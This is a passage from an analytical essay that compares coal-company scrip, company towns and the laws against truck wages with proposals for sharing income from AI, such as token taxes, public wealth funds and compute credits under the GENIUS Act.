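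Nobody in Gary, the U.S. Steel town where the company's superintendent acted as mayor, could have called on the police in this way. Neither could miners in Logan County. e-WV's *Mine Wars* lists the county's sheriff, Don Chafin, among the powerful officials they fought. Even friendly officials could not protect people for long. A local jury acquitted Hatfield, but Baldwin-Felts agents shot him dead on the courthouse steps in August 1921, when he had to appear on another charge. About 10,000 miners then took up arms against the companies and their guards. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Coal Mining Massacre America Forgot* describes private planes dropping bleach and shrapnel bombs on the union's headquarters. The fighting stopped only when President Harding sent federal troops.

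The union lost the mine wars. Miners began joining it again in 1933, when a federal law under President Roosevelt guaranteed workers the right to bargain collectively, according to Alexander's *West Virginia Mine Wars*. Within a few years the union won contracts that freed miners from company houses and stores. Where scrip survived, it was an advance that miners could refuse.

Miners failed to end these practices by striking and fighting in 1921, but succeeded about twelve years later with the help of a new law. Most of their allies were voters and politicians outside the coalfields. The law protected only the right to bargain, so miners still had to be able to stop coal production, or the companies would have had no reason to sign a contract.

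### How coal companies kept local government weak

In places like Matewan, the vote also gave miners leverage, but only as far as the elected government was able to act. *Company Towns* (Elder, 2025) argues that coal companies kept local governments short of money and staff, partly so that voters could not use them against the companies.

A coal company was usually the only large taxpayer in its area, so a better-funded county would have been spending mainly the company's money. The company could instead build a school or hire a policeman itself and keep control of both. It could not move the coal, so it could not threaten to leave as a factory owner might, and this gave it a strong reason to control the local government. Even if voters elected a sheriff who sympathised with the union, he could do little without deputies. In southern Illinois, a union official who became sheriff withheld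 police protection from strikebreakers, and a mob attacked them. In Pennsylvania, a local government that favoured the union deputised union members during a strike, but the company's own police outmatched them.

Elder tested the argument in Illinois, Indiana, Kentucky, Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia. Her first test, a difference-in-differences, compares changes in public employment over time in 22 counties where coal arrived suddenly and 280 where it never employed more than 5 percent of the workforce. In the 22 counties, coal grew from less than 5 percent of the workforce to at least 20 percent between one census and the next, and eventually reached 40 percent. In Harlan County, Kentucky, for example, 19 people worked in coal in 1910 and 5,267 in 1920. If public employment in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, allowing for state and population, any gap that opened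 after coal arrived was probably due to coal.

Before the mines came, coal counties were not falling further behind other counties. Over the next 40 years, they fell behind by the equivalent of about 25 local government workers per 100,000 residents. For comparison, Berks and Lancaster counties in Pennsylvania each had about 159,000 residents in 1900, and their local governments employed 117 and 156 people. A gap of that size could mean about a quarter fewer clerks, police officers and assessors in a county. The count excludes teachers because the census did not separate public from private ones.

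The 22 counties might be unusual, and coal companies might have chosen places where government was already weak. Elder's second test addresses this by using the amount of coal in the ground as an instrument, a variable that affects mining employment but should not affect local government in any other way. The coal was there long before the counties were. The main worry is that coal often lies under rugged land, which might keep governments small for other reasons, but Elder finds that the link between coal and ruggedness disappears within the same state.

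| Compared with a county without coal | Before 1950 | After 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Local government employment | 11 percent lower | Only slightly lower |
| Property tax revenue | 10 percent lower | Lower by a similar amount, shrinking over time |
| Local government spending | No estimate | Lower, shrinking over time |

The figures before 1950 are for a county at the 75th percentile for coal industry size. For the later period, Elder measured the effect of coal's importance to a county in 1920. Public employment mostly recovered 50 or 60 years after the mines arrived, but counties that had once depended on coal still collected less tax and spent less towards the end of the century.

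The tests show that governments were smaller, but not why. Elder's evidence on motive comes from historical accounts, such as those of companies hiring lawyers to lower their tax valuations. When Kentucky later used state staff to value coal property, they found twice as much wealth as the local assessors had. Residents can still get good services under a small government if the company provides them, as United Fruit did in Costa Rica. Elder thinks coal companies generally did not, perhaps because miners were not mobile enough to demand them. This is hard to reconcile with Fishback's finding that miners changed jobs often, although blacklists may have limited where union men could find work.

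Most mining unions put little effort into local politics. They pressed employers for better wages and lobbied state and federal governments for protection. This made sense while a strike could stop coal production, but it left members with weak local governments when the mines stopped hiring.

### When the mines needed fewer men

After 1950 companies bought machines that cut and loaded coal in one operation. West Virginia had roughly 120,000 miners in 1950 and fewer than 50,000 ten years later, while output fell much less. The union's president, John L. Lewis, had accepted the machines. In return, the remaining miners got higher wages, and companies paid a fixed sum on every ton into a fund for miners' health care and pensions.

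For a while this gave people who no longer worked a share of the income from coal. The fund opened ten hospitals in Appalachia in the mid-1950s. But its income depended on how much coal union mines produced, and when money ran short in the early 1960s, it withdrew medical cover from many unemployed miners and gave up the hospitals. Miners who had lost their jobs could not strike to keep their benefits, so they had to rely on the union, whose bargaining power came from the men still working.

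The companies had less reason to keep up the towns, and many sold the houses to their tenants or tore them down. Tenants who bought their houses now had what earlier miners had wanted, a home the company could not take away, but the jobs were disappearing. By the 1980s coal employed less than a tenth of the workforce in most of Elder's 22 counties. She suggests that stronger governments might have prepared residents better by investing in schools and roads before the mines declined, but no study has yet tested this.

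Mechanisation is closer to the hypothetical AI economy than anything earlier in the camps' history, because the company kept producing after it stopped needing the residents. One large difference is that many unemployed miners moved to factory jobs in northern cities, but people would have no similar jobs to move to if AI did nearly all paid work.

### Samsung's chip workers

AI gave some workers more leverage in 2026. The AI boom had brought enormous profits to Samsung Electronics, which makes memory chips. Its largest union planned to strike from 21 May, and the company agreed to new bonuses the day before. Choi Seung-ho, the union's leader, had said in April that an 18-day strike would cost 18 trillion won (about $12 billion) in operating profit. *최승호 삼성 노조위원장 “파업 전제로 교섭 진행했던 건 아냐”* (권, 2026) reports that Choi told legislators in October that the union had not negotiated on the premise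 of a strike, but the company plainly knew what one would cost.

Employees in Samsung's chip division could receive up to 600 million won each, about $397,000, according to Nam (2026), in *Samsung Electronics' largest union urges withdrawal of local voucher wage bill*. Those who make phones and televisions were to get company shares worth about 6 million won. Samsung defends the gap by pointing out that their division was doing much worse. Lee (2026) reports in *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks* that the phone and television workers' union has since demanded the equivalent of 1,000 shares for each employee. The chip bonuses are due in early 2027, but another Samsung union plans to ask a court to block them, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자 전삼노 “성과급 추인 거절”…초기업 “합의 유효”*.

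A small workforce can have great leverage if each person's work supports a large profit. Samsung's rival SK hynix expected an operating profit of 250 trillion won in 2026 with about 35,000 employees, or roughly 7 billion won each. *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* (Nam, 2026) puts the resulting bonuses at about 700 million won per employee, with 60 percent paid in shares. Workers elsewhere might gain similar leverage while automation is still incomplete.

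The state can also limit this power. South Korea's labour ministry later issued guidance that bonuses tied to a share of profits cannot be the subject of a labour dispute. In July the same union opposed a bill that would let employers pay part of wages in local gift certificates if workers or their union agreed. Its members had accepted a bonus in shares, which they can eventually sell, but the union said the certificates would undermine the whole system of paying wages.

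Hyundai's union tried to use its current leverage to keep some for the future by demanding that the carmaker get workers' consent before bringing in new technology. It said "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Samsung's $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). The coal union did nearly the opposite in 1950, when it accepted the machines and asked for a share of what they produced. A veto protects jobs only while workers can enforce it, and a share of output also depends on someone being able to make the company pay.

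### Taxing AI use

People who have no work to withhold would need another way to influence AI owners. The most familiar way is to elect a government that taxes the owners. Whether this worked would depend on how capable the government was, as it did in the coal counties. A tax office that could not tell how much computing a company sold would have the same problem as the Kentucky assessors who could not value coal.

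Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models. The seller would pay the government a percentage of the price of the tokens it billed. Small AI companies and businesses that use AI to make something else would not pay. The tax would go to the country where the customer is, so a company could not avoid it by moving its data centres, and countries without AI companies of their own would also receive revenue.

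Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to independently check the token counts. If that failed, the government would charge a standard rate for each type of model. As a last resort, auditors would examine the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues accept that the first two methods do not work yet, and that a firm running an open-weight model on its own machines could avoid the checks entirely. They suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such firms.

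They also argue that a token tax would raise steadier revenue than a tax on computation. If a company found a way to produce the same text with half the computation, a tax on computation would raise half as much, while the number of tokens would stay the same. But their tax is a percentage of the price, which would probably fall too. A 10 percent tax on tokens that cost $5 per million raises 50 cents per million. If the price fell by 90 percent, the tax would raise 5 cents, and people would have to buy ten times as many tokens to keep revenue steady. A fixed charge per token, like the coal union's charge per ton, would avoid this but would become a growing share of the price as the price fell.

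Irwin and colleagues think governments should pass the tax early, before they come to depend on AI for revenue and have less reason to care about citizens. The history of coal gives this some support. States in the region did not widely tax coal as it left the ground until the 1970s, after most of the jobs had gone. Governments can also act late, as Kentucky's state government did when it interfered more with coal companies as the industry weakened. But AI owners in the hypothetical economy would be growing stronger, so waiting would be riskier.

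The tax would raise money for a government, but people would still depend on their votes to get a share of it. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, the government would have a strong reason to keep them happy, like the government of a county with one coal company. Smaller countries might not be able to pass the tax. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed American digital companies, and Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together.

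### Receiving the income or controlling the machines

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would make the public a part-owner. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), an essay published by the research group Epoch AI, ranks such schemes by how much control they give people over the assets that produce the income. The table follows the essay's order and adds what people could do if the payments fell.

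| Scheme | How people receive money | What they could do if it fell |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts from AI owners | The owners choose to pay | Protest, or appeal to other owners |
| Universal basic income | The government taxes and pays cash | Elect a different government |
| Public wealth fund | The government owns shares and pays out dividends | Elect a government that would use its votes as a shareholder |
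| Personal shares | Each person owns shares | Vote as shareholders, or sell |
| Personal shares with "kill switches" | Each person owns particular machines | Shut them down |

A public fund's control over a company would depend on the size of its stake and on whether its shares carried votes. The 5 percent stake that OpenAI later suggested would bring in dividends, but other shareholders could easily outvote the fund. The 50 percent that Senator Sanders proposed would let a government block most decisions. Trammell and Ho point out that a large public fund acting for everyone might have more influence than millions of small shareholders acting separately. A fund would also keep receiving dividends if the company moved abroad, whereas a government might no longer be able to tax it.

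If people could sell their personal shares, many who needed money might do so, and ownership could become concentrated again. A legal ban on sales would keep ownership spread out, but a family could not turn its shares into rent money, much as a miner could not raise cash from scrip that nobody would buy. Trammell and Ho suggest that limits on selling might still be worthwhile because concentrated ownership could let a few people dominate everyone else.

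Kill switches would come closest to restoring the power to strike. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and could be very dangerous if badly designed, and they use it mainly to show what direct control would mean. Kill switches would also have the same problems as strikes. If 100 million people each controlled an equal part of the machines, one person who switched off their share would lose the income from it, and nobody else would notice. People would need something like a union to act together. An owner who was free to build more machines could replace the ones that were switched off, just as planters replaced strikers.

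Trammell and Ho are not sure that people need this much control. Every developed country has long supported many people whose labour it does not value highly, especially the elderly. Wealthy taxpayers keep paying partly because they expect the state to punish anyone who stops, and such an arrangement might last even if most people did no work. But pensioners live among workers who support their parents and expect to grow old themselves, so pensions are weaker evidence of what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

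### Evidence that votes can replace the strike

The best evidence would come from people who can vote but have no work to withhold. Researchers could compare what governments pay disabled or unemployed residents before and after they gain the vote. If payments rose and stayed higher through recessions, the vote would be giving these residents bargaining power they could not get from their labour. Researchers would have to exclude places where unions were striking for the same benefits.

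Former coal counties offer another way to test whether political power can replace the leverage people lose with their jobs. When the mines mechanised, some counties had fairly strong local governments and others had almost none. If counties with stronger governments kept better schools and clinics in the following decades than others with similar job losses, political power would have made up for at least some of the lost leverage. If both kinds declined equally, the vote would look much less useful to people without jobs. Researchers would need to control for wealth and distance from cities, because the stronger governments were probably in richer places.

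Alaska comes closer to the AI case, because it pays every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the payment during a budget crisis. Two years later voters elected a governor who had promised to restore it in full, but the legislature has continued to set the amount each year, usually below the old formula. Alaskans could not strike against the fund, and their votes have preserved the dividend without guaranteeing its size. Alaska is a mild test of whether votes can protect such a payment, since most residents have other income and the money they lost helped pay for public services. A stronger test would be a case where a government tried to cut a payment most voters lived on, in a country that could run without their work.

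## Which laws ended scrip, and what they would mean for AI companies' money

A government can control the form of people's income even if it cannot guarantee the amount. English laws against paying workers in goods go back to about 1464. For centuries Parliament passed these laws for one trade at a time, such as wool in 1726. In 1831 it replaced them with a single Truck Act, which required employers in mining, iron, textiles and many other trades to pay wages in coin.

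The 1831 Act still let an employer deduct rent, medicine, fuel and, in mines, the cost of tools and materials from a worker's wages if the worker agreed in writing. The Flat Top miner of 1895 paid his company $14.80 a month for things like these, so if he had agreed in writing, most of his pay statement would have been legal in Britain, though the scrip would not. No inspectors enforced the Act, and a worker usually had to take his employer to court himself. Disraeli was still describing a crowded tommy shop in *Sybil*, published fourteen years after the Act passed.

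In 1887 Parliament extended the law to nearly all manual workers and gave factory and mine inspectors the job of enforcing it. Employers could no longer tell workers where to spend their wages or dismiss them for shopping elsewhere. They could not charge interest on customary advances on wages, and if a worker sued for unpaid wages, the employer could not deduct a debt at the company's shop from the claim.

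Courts then ruled in 1888 and 1889 that "wages" meant what a worker was due after agreed deductions, so employers could still take large fines out of workers' pay. A third Act, in 1896, required fines and charges for materials or spoiled work to be reasonable and to follow a written contract or posted notice. It also barred employers from profiting from them. Enforcement was modest. From 1904 to 1906, prosecutors brought 136 cases under this Act and won 93, with average penalties of less than £2.

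Parliament had to keep widening the law because an employer who paid in coin could take some of it back in other ways. An AI company required by law to pay people in dollars could likewise charge them for keeping an account or subtract the price of a subscription before paying.

Parliament repealed the Truck Acts in 1986, when the right to be paid in coin had become an obstacle to paying wages through banks. The law that replaced them, now part of the Employment Rights Act 1996, mainly limits deductions from wages. It counts a voucher as wages if the voucher has a fixed value in money and the worker can exchange it for money, goods or services. A £100 compute credit might therefore count as wages, while a credit for 20 million AI tokens might not, because its value in pounds changes. Employers cannot use either to meet the minimum wage, but above that level British law restricts vouchers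 less than it did in 1887.

### Why tokens good only for merchandise were legal

The first American laws that affected scrip protected the government's money, not workers. In the summer of 1862, the metal in small coins became worth more than their face value. The coins disappeared from circulation, so businesses issued their own small change. Congress responded in July by authorising postage stamps as currency and banning private notes and tokens for less than a dollar if the issuer intended them to circulate as money. In 1864 it banned private gold and silver coins intended for use as money.

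In *United States v. Van Auken* (1877), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the ban covered only promises to pay money. It therefore did not apply to fifty-cent notes issued by a furnace company in Bangor, Michigan, which the company promised to pay in goods at its store.

Timberlake explains in the FEE essay that courts applied the same distinction to coal scrip. They allowed tokens that could buy only merchandise until payday, but not tokens that holders could exchange for cash on demand. It made no difference whether a token was metal or pasteboard. The courts also thought nobody would confuse scrip with official coins. One fifty-cent token that a court examined weighed a fifth as much as a real fifty-cent piece.

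The result was bad for workers, although nobody seems to have intended it. The law prohibited scrip that a miner could exchange for dollars whenever he liked, which was the kind that would have helped him most. Companies that wanted to obey the law therefore had a reason to make their scrip less useful.

Timberlake calls the promise to redeem scrip on payday "only a flourish" that helped companies avoid the bans. He also thinks the government tolerated scrip because there was too little of it to threaten official money, and would have enforced the law much more strictly if scrip had spread across the country. This is conjecture, but if he is right, it matters for AI credits, which could reach far more people than any mining company's tokens.

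Both bans are still in the federal criminal code. At $5 per million tokens, a credit for 1,000 AI tokens is worth half a cent, well below the one-dollar limit. It would probably be legal under the reasoning in *Van Auken* if its holder could exchange it only for AI services.

### State laws and the Act of 1938

American states treated scrip as a wage issue. Judges in Pennsylvania in 1886 and West Virginia in 1889 struck down early laws against paying workers in store orders or scrip, ruling that workers and employers were free to make whatever contracts they wanted. The judges assumed that a miner could refuse scrip as easily as a company could offer it.

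The U.S. Supreme Court took a different view in *Knoxville Iron Company v. Harbison* (1901), upholding a Tennessee law that required employers who paid in store orders to redeem them in cash. Harbison was a broker who had bought the company's coal orders from its workers. The law gave him the same right to cash as the workers, so a broker could pay more for an order than if he could only exchange it for coal.

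State laws often covered only some employers. In 1914 the Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that applied only to mining and manufacturing companies, and Wisconsin exempted its lumber companies. West Virginia had passed what Timberlake calls a "wide open" scrip law by 1925, so a miner's right to cash could depend on which state he worked in.

The federal government first regulated the form of wages across many industries in the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938. The Act set a minimum wage, initially 25 cents an hour. It let employers count the reasonable cost of housing, meals and similar goods towards this minimum. The Labor Department has also let them count goods from company stores, but employers cannot include their profit on any of these.

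The department's rule on scrip, 29 CFR 531.34, bars employers from paying these wages in tokens or coupons, but employers may use them to keep track of what a worker has earned or bought before payday. Suppose a worker is legally owed $20 for the period. He draws $9 in scrip and spends $7 of it at the company store, on goods that cost the company $6. The company can count the $6 toward his wages and must pay the other $14 in cash. It cannot count the $2 in scrip he has not spent or charge him for lost tokens.

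The 1938 Act thus left the standard system of scrip advances largely intact. It also did little for workers who earned well above the minimum, such as union coal miners, because the rule applies only to the pay the Act requires. An employer that had paid that amount in cash could pay the rest in scrip, unless state law prohibited it.

This helps explain why writers give different dates for the end of American scrip. Those who say 1938 mean the Act, while those who say 1967 probably mean the rule on scrip, which the Labor Department published in its current form that September. The minimum wage also began to cover some farm workers that year. Neither date marks the end of scrip, since one collector's catalogue lists company stores that used it as late as 1958.

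Union contracts, cars and mechanisation also reduced the demand for scrip, and laws that required more frequent paydays shortened the time families had to cover between them. The law made it harder to force scrip on workers, but scrip survived for two decades after 1938, which suggests that the law alone did not end it. A better test would compare mining counties on either side of a state line where only one state began to require cash redemption. If scrip disappeared at the same rate in both, roads and union contracts were probably more important than the law.

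### Mexico's ruling on store vouchers

Mexico's constitution has contained a more direct ban since 1917. It requires employers to pay wages in legal tender and forbids them to substitute merchandise, vouchers or tokens. Another clause voids any contract term that directly or indirectly requires workers to buy from a particular shop. The drafters were targeting the *tienda de raya*, the old estate shop.

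In September 2008 Mexico's Supreme Court ruled that Walmart's Mexican subsidiary had violated the constitution by giving employees part of their pay in vouchers that only its own stores accepted. The court compared the practice to the estate shops of a century earlier. Walmart's employees could live where they liked, not in a company town, and had plenty of other supermarkets nearby, but the court still ruled against the vouchers because they sent part of the employees' earnings back to their employer.

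Grocery vouchers that many shops accept remain a common benefit in Mexico. Osorio's scale similarly separates credits tied to one provider from credits workers can spend at several. An AI company that paid part of its employees' wages in credits for its own models would be close to Walmart's position, unless the credits were only for use in their work.

### What the GENIUS Act covers

American law now permits private money that people can redeem for dollars, as long as the issuer has approval. U.S. Congress' *Guiding and Establishing National Innovation for U.S. Stablecoins Act* (2025), known as the GENIUS Act, requires the issuer of a payment stablecoin to hold at least a dollar of safe assets, such as cash, bank deposits and government debt due within 93 days, for every dollar of coins. The issuer must publish how people can redeem the coins and what it charges, and only regulators can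 decide to restrict redemptions. Anyone who knowingly takes part in issuing a payment stablecoin without approval can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to five years.

A public company whose main business is not finance also needs unanimous approval from a federal committee to issue a stablecoin, directly or through a subsidiary. The committee consists of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. They must find that the coin would not endanger the financial system. They must also find that the company will not sell payment data or use it to target advertising without consent, and will not make customers buy its other products as a condition of service.

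The same barrier applies to foreign companies, even privately held ones, but not to private American companies. A private AI company in the United States would still need a licensed issuer. If it set up a subsidiary to issue the coin, the general ban on tying might not fully protect customers, because the ban covers products that the issuer and its subsidiaries sell, and the AI company would be the issuer's parent.

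An AI company might also put its name on a coin that another firm issues. Treasury's *GENIUS Act Regulations on Payment Stablecoin Issuance, Offer, and Sale* (August 2026) proposed that a coin's issuer is whoever must redeem it and promises to keep its value stable. A company that only lent its brand would not be the issuer, but it could be guilty of a crime if it knowingly helped an unlicensed issuer. Treasury asked the public whether this approach was right.

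The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, 18 months after it became law. It would have taken effect earlier if the main regulators had issued final rules more than 120 days before that date. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, announced its final rule in October 2026, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). That was too late to bring the date forward. Exchanges and other crypto businesses have until July 2028 to stop selling coins from unapproved issuers, according to the law firm Orrick's *Treasury proposes rule defining key terms and prohibitions for payment stablecoin issuance* (2026). Comments on Treasury's proposal closed on 19 October.

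The committee missed Congress's July 2026 deadline to explain how it would apply the barrier to non-financial companies. In August, Treasury still expected it to issue regulations or guidance.

### The merchandise-only gap today

Credits that buy only AI services appear to fall outside the U.S. GENIUS Act. The Act covers a credit only if it has every feature in the definition of a payment stablecoin.

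| Feature | Ordinary compute credit | Compute credit on a blockchain | AI company's dollar coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its record is on a shared, cryptographically secured ledger | No | Yes | Yes |
| People use it, or its issuer designed it, for payment | Usually only to the issuer | Possibly | Yes |
| The issuer must redeem it for a fixed amount of money | No | No | Yes |
| The issuer promises a stable value in money | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms | Yes |
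| Payment stablecoin under the Act | No | No | Yes |

Credits kept in a company's own database would not meet the Act's first requirement. Moving them to a blockchain, a shared public ledger, would not bring them under the Act, because it covers only assets that can be redeemed for national currency or bank deposits. ClawCoin, a proposed currency whose value follows the price of compute, would probably fall outside the Act as well, because the amount its reserve fund paid for each coin would change with the compute price index.

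The same gap helped scrip survive. Both the old and new laws on private money cover issuers who promise cash, but not those who promise only goods or services. The old law could make it a crime to issue tokens redeemable for cash, whereas the new one requires a licence and reserves. But an AI owner that wanted to avoid regulation would still have a reason to give people credit that can't be exchanged for cash, even though it is less useful to them.

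Coal companies could issue scrip partly because workers had to wait until payday for cash. Under Treasury's proposal, an AI company could not avoid the GENIUS Act just by making holders wait to redeem its coins. A coin would count as a payment stablecoin from the day the company issued it, even if holders could not redeem it for another six months.

The proposal also includes questions about whether to cover coins that people can redeem for something close to money, such as shares in a credit union. One is whether to cover coins redeemable for a company's own debts, if the public commonly regards those debts as easy to turn into bank deposits. Compute credits in 2026 are nothing like this. If so many people accepted them that anyone could quickly sell them for dollars, regulators might have an argument for including them, although it would stretch the words of the Act.

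Credits outside the Act are still subject to some regulation. The federal bank regulator's March proposal, OCC's *Implementing the Guiding and Establishing National Innovation for U.S. Stablecoins Act* (2026), did not address stablecoins that don't meet the Act's definition, but it noted that Congress had left state consumer protection laws in place. Federal law also requires money on a store gift card to stay valid for at least five years. That rule covers cards people have paid for and exempts most promotional ones, so it might not protect someone who received compute credits as a gift.

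### People who are not employees

The Truck Acts, the 1938 Act and Mexico's constitution all regulate what employers owe workers. If an AI owner gave credits to the general public, those credits would not be wages. Under universal basic compute, someone could receive most of their income in credits that only one company accepted, and none of these laws would entitle them to cash.

The 1938 Act would not fully protect employees either. Employers cannot count tools of the trade towards the minimum wage, and the Labor Department treats miners' explosives and lamps as such tools. An AI token budget for work would presumably qualify too. But a software engineer earns far more than the minimum wage, so federal law would not prevent an employer from paying part of the salary above that minimum in credits.

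Some state laws are stricter. California prohibits employers from paying wages in scrip, coupons or anything else that workers can redeem only for merchandise. A company might try to avoid this by agreeing a lower cash salary from the start and describing the credits as a benefit. A court would then have to decide whether the credits were wages, much as British judges in the 1880s had to decide what "wages" meant.

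Extending the ban on scrip to the public would also be difficult. A miner paid in scrip had already earned the money, so requiring payment in dollars only made his employer pay what it owed. But an AI owner that gave away credits voluntarily could respond to such a law by giving away less. The 1938 Act partly protected workers from this problem by setting a minimum wage as well as limiting the form of payment. A law for people who are not employees would need an equivalent minimum, and someone with a duty to pay it.

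### Possible rules for AI credits

Lawmakers who wanted to close the merchandise-only gap could choose from several rules. Each resembles something that already exists, and each has a cost.

| Rule | Similar existing law | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cash redemption | Tennessee's law on store orders; the GENIUS Act | Companies may give out fewer credits |
| Right to resell | Tennessee's protection for people who bought store orders | The issuer loses some paying customers |
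| No expiry | Five-year minimum for gift cards | Unused credits build up as a debt |
| Acceptance by rivals | American food benefits, which many shops accept | Suppliers depend on the issuer to pay them |
| Separate issuer and seller | The GENIUS Act's barrier for non-financial companies | Fees for a second company |

Cash redemption would help holders most, because they could pay rent or buy from anyone. But an issuer might object to the expense. Suppose an AI owner gives each person $100 of credits a month, people use half, and each dollar of services costs 30 cents to supply. The scheme costs the owner $15 a person, but it could cost $100 if people could redeem everything for cash. An owner unwilling to spend more than $15 would have to cut the payment to $15 in cash, and people would lose the $50 of services they had been using. Whether they would be better off depends on how much they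 valued those services.

Reserves would protect people if the issuer failed, but they would tie up money. If a million people each held $100 in credits, stablecoin rules would require an AI company to hold $100 million in safe assets, which it could not spend on data centres. The law would also have to specify who may redeem credits. Treasury notes that only certain intermediaries may redeem some stablecoins, and according to the OCC, most people sell their coins on trading platforms instead. Someone with a small balance might then have to accept the market price, like a miner selling scrip in town.

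A right to resell credits would cost the issuer less than a right to redeem them for cash, but it would also protect holders less. This is because the resale price of credits that only the issuer accepts falls when the issuer raises its prices. Tennessee avoided this problem by giving people who bought scrip the right to redeem it for cash. An issuer that lost paying customers to resale might also reduce any free allowance.

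If the law banned expiry, unused credits could accumulate quickly. If a million people left $50 unspent every month, the company would owe them $600 million of services after a year. It would need spare machines in case many of them spent their savings at once. The ban would do little for people whose credits were in AI tokens, because the price of tokens for a given level of AI has been falling fast. To be useful, it would have to preserve the credits' value in dollars or their share of the company's capacity.

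If rivals had to accept a company's credits, people could leave a supplier without first finding a buyer for their credits. The issuer would have to pay the rival, and because one model's tokens are not equivalent to another's, the companies would need to agree on what the credits are worth in money. A small supplier could fail if a large issuer paid late. Food benefits avoid this problem because the government pays the shops. Frequent negotiations could also make it easier for rivals to fix prices, so a regulator would probably have to set the terms.

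Separating the issuer from the seller would prevent an AI company from both deciding how much money people had and setting the prices they paid. Banks have long argued for a similar separation. In the Financial Services Forum's *Joint Trades Letter on the GENIUS Act*, financial trade groups ask regulators to apply the act's barrier for non-financial companies in line with the American policy of separating banking from commerce. These groups have an interest in the outcome, because a technology company's stablecoin could compete with bank deposits.

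Besides the fees, separate companies might each add their own markup, a problem Fishback thinks mines avoided by owning their stores. But a mine kept its store's prices low because it needed to attract workers. An AI owner that did not need the people holding its credits would have less reason to keep prices low, so separation would lose less than it would have in a coal camp.
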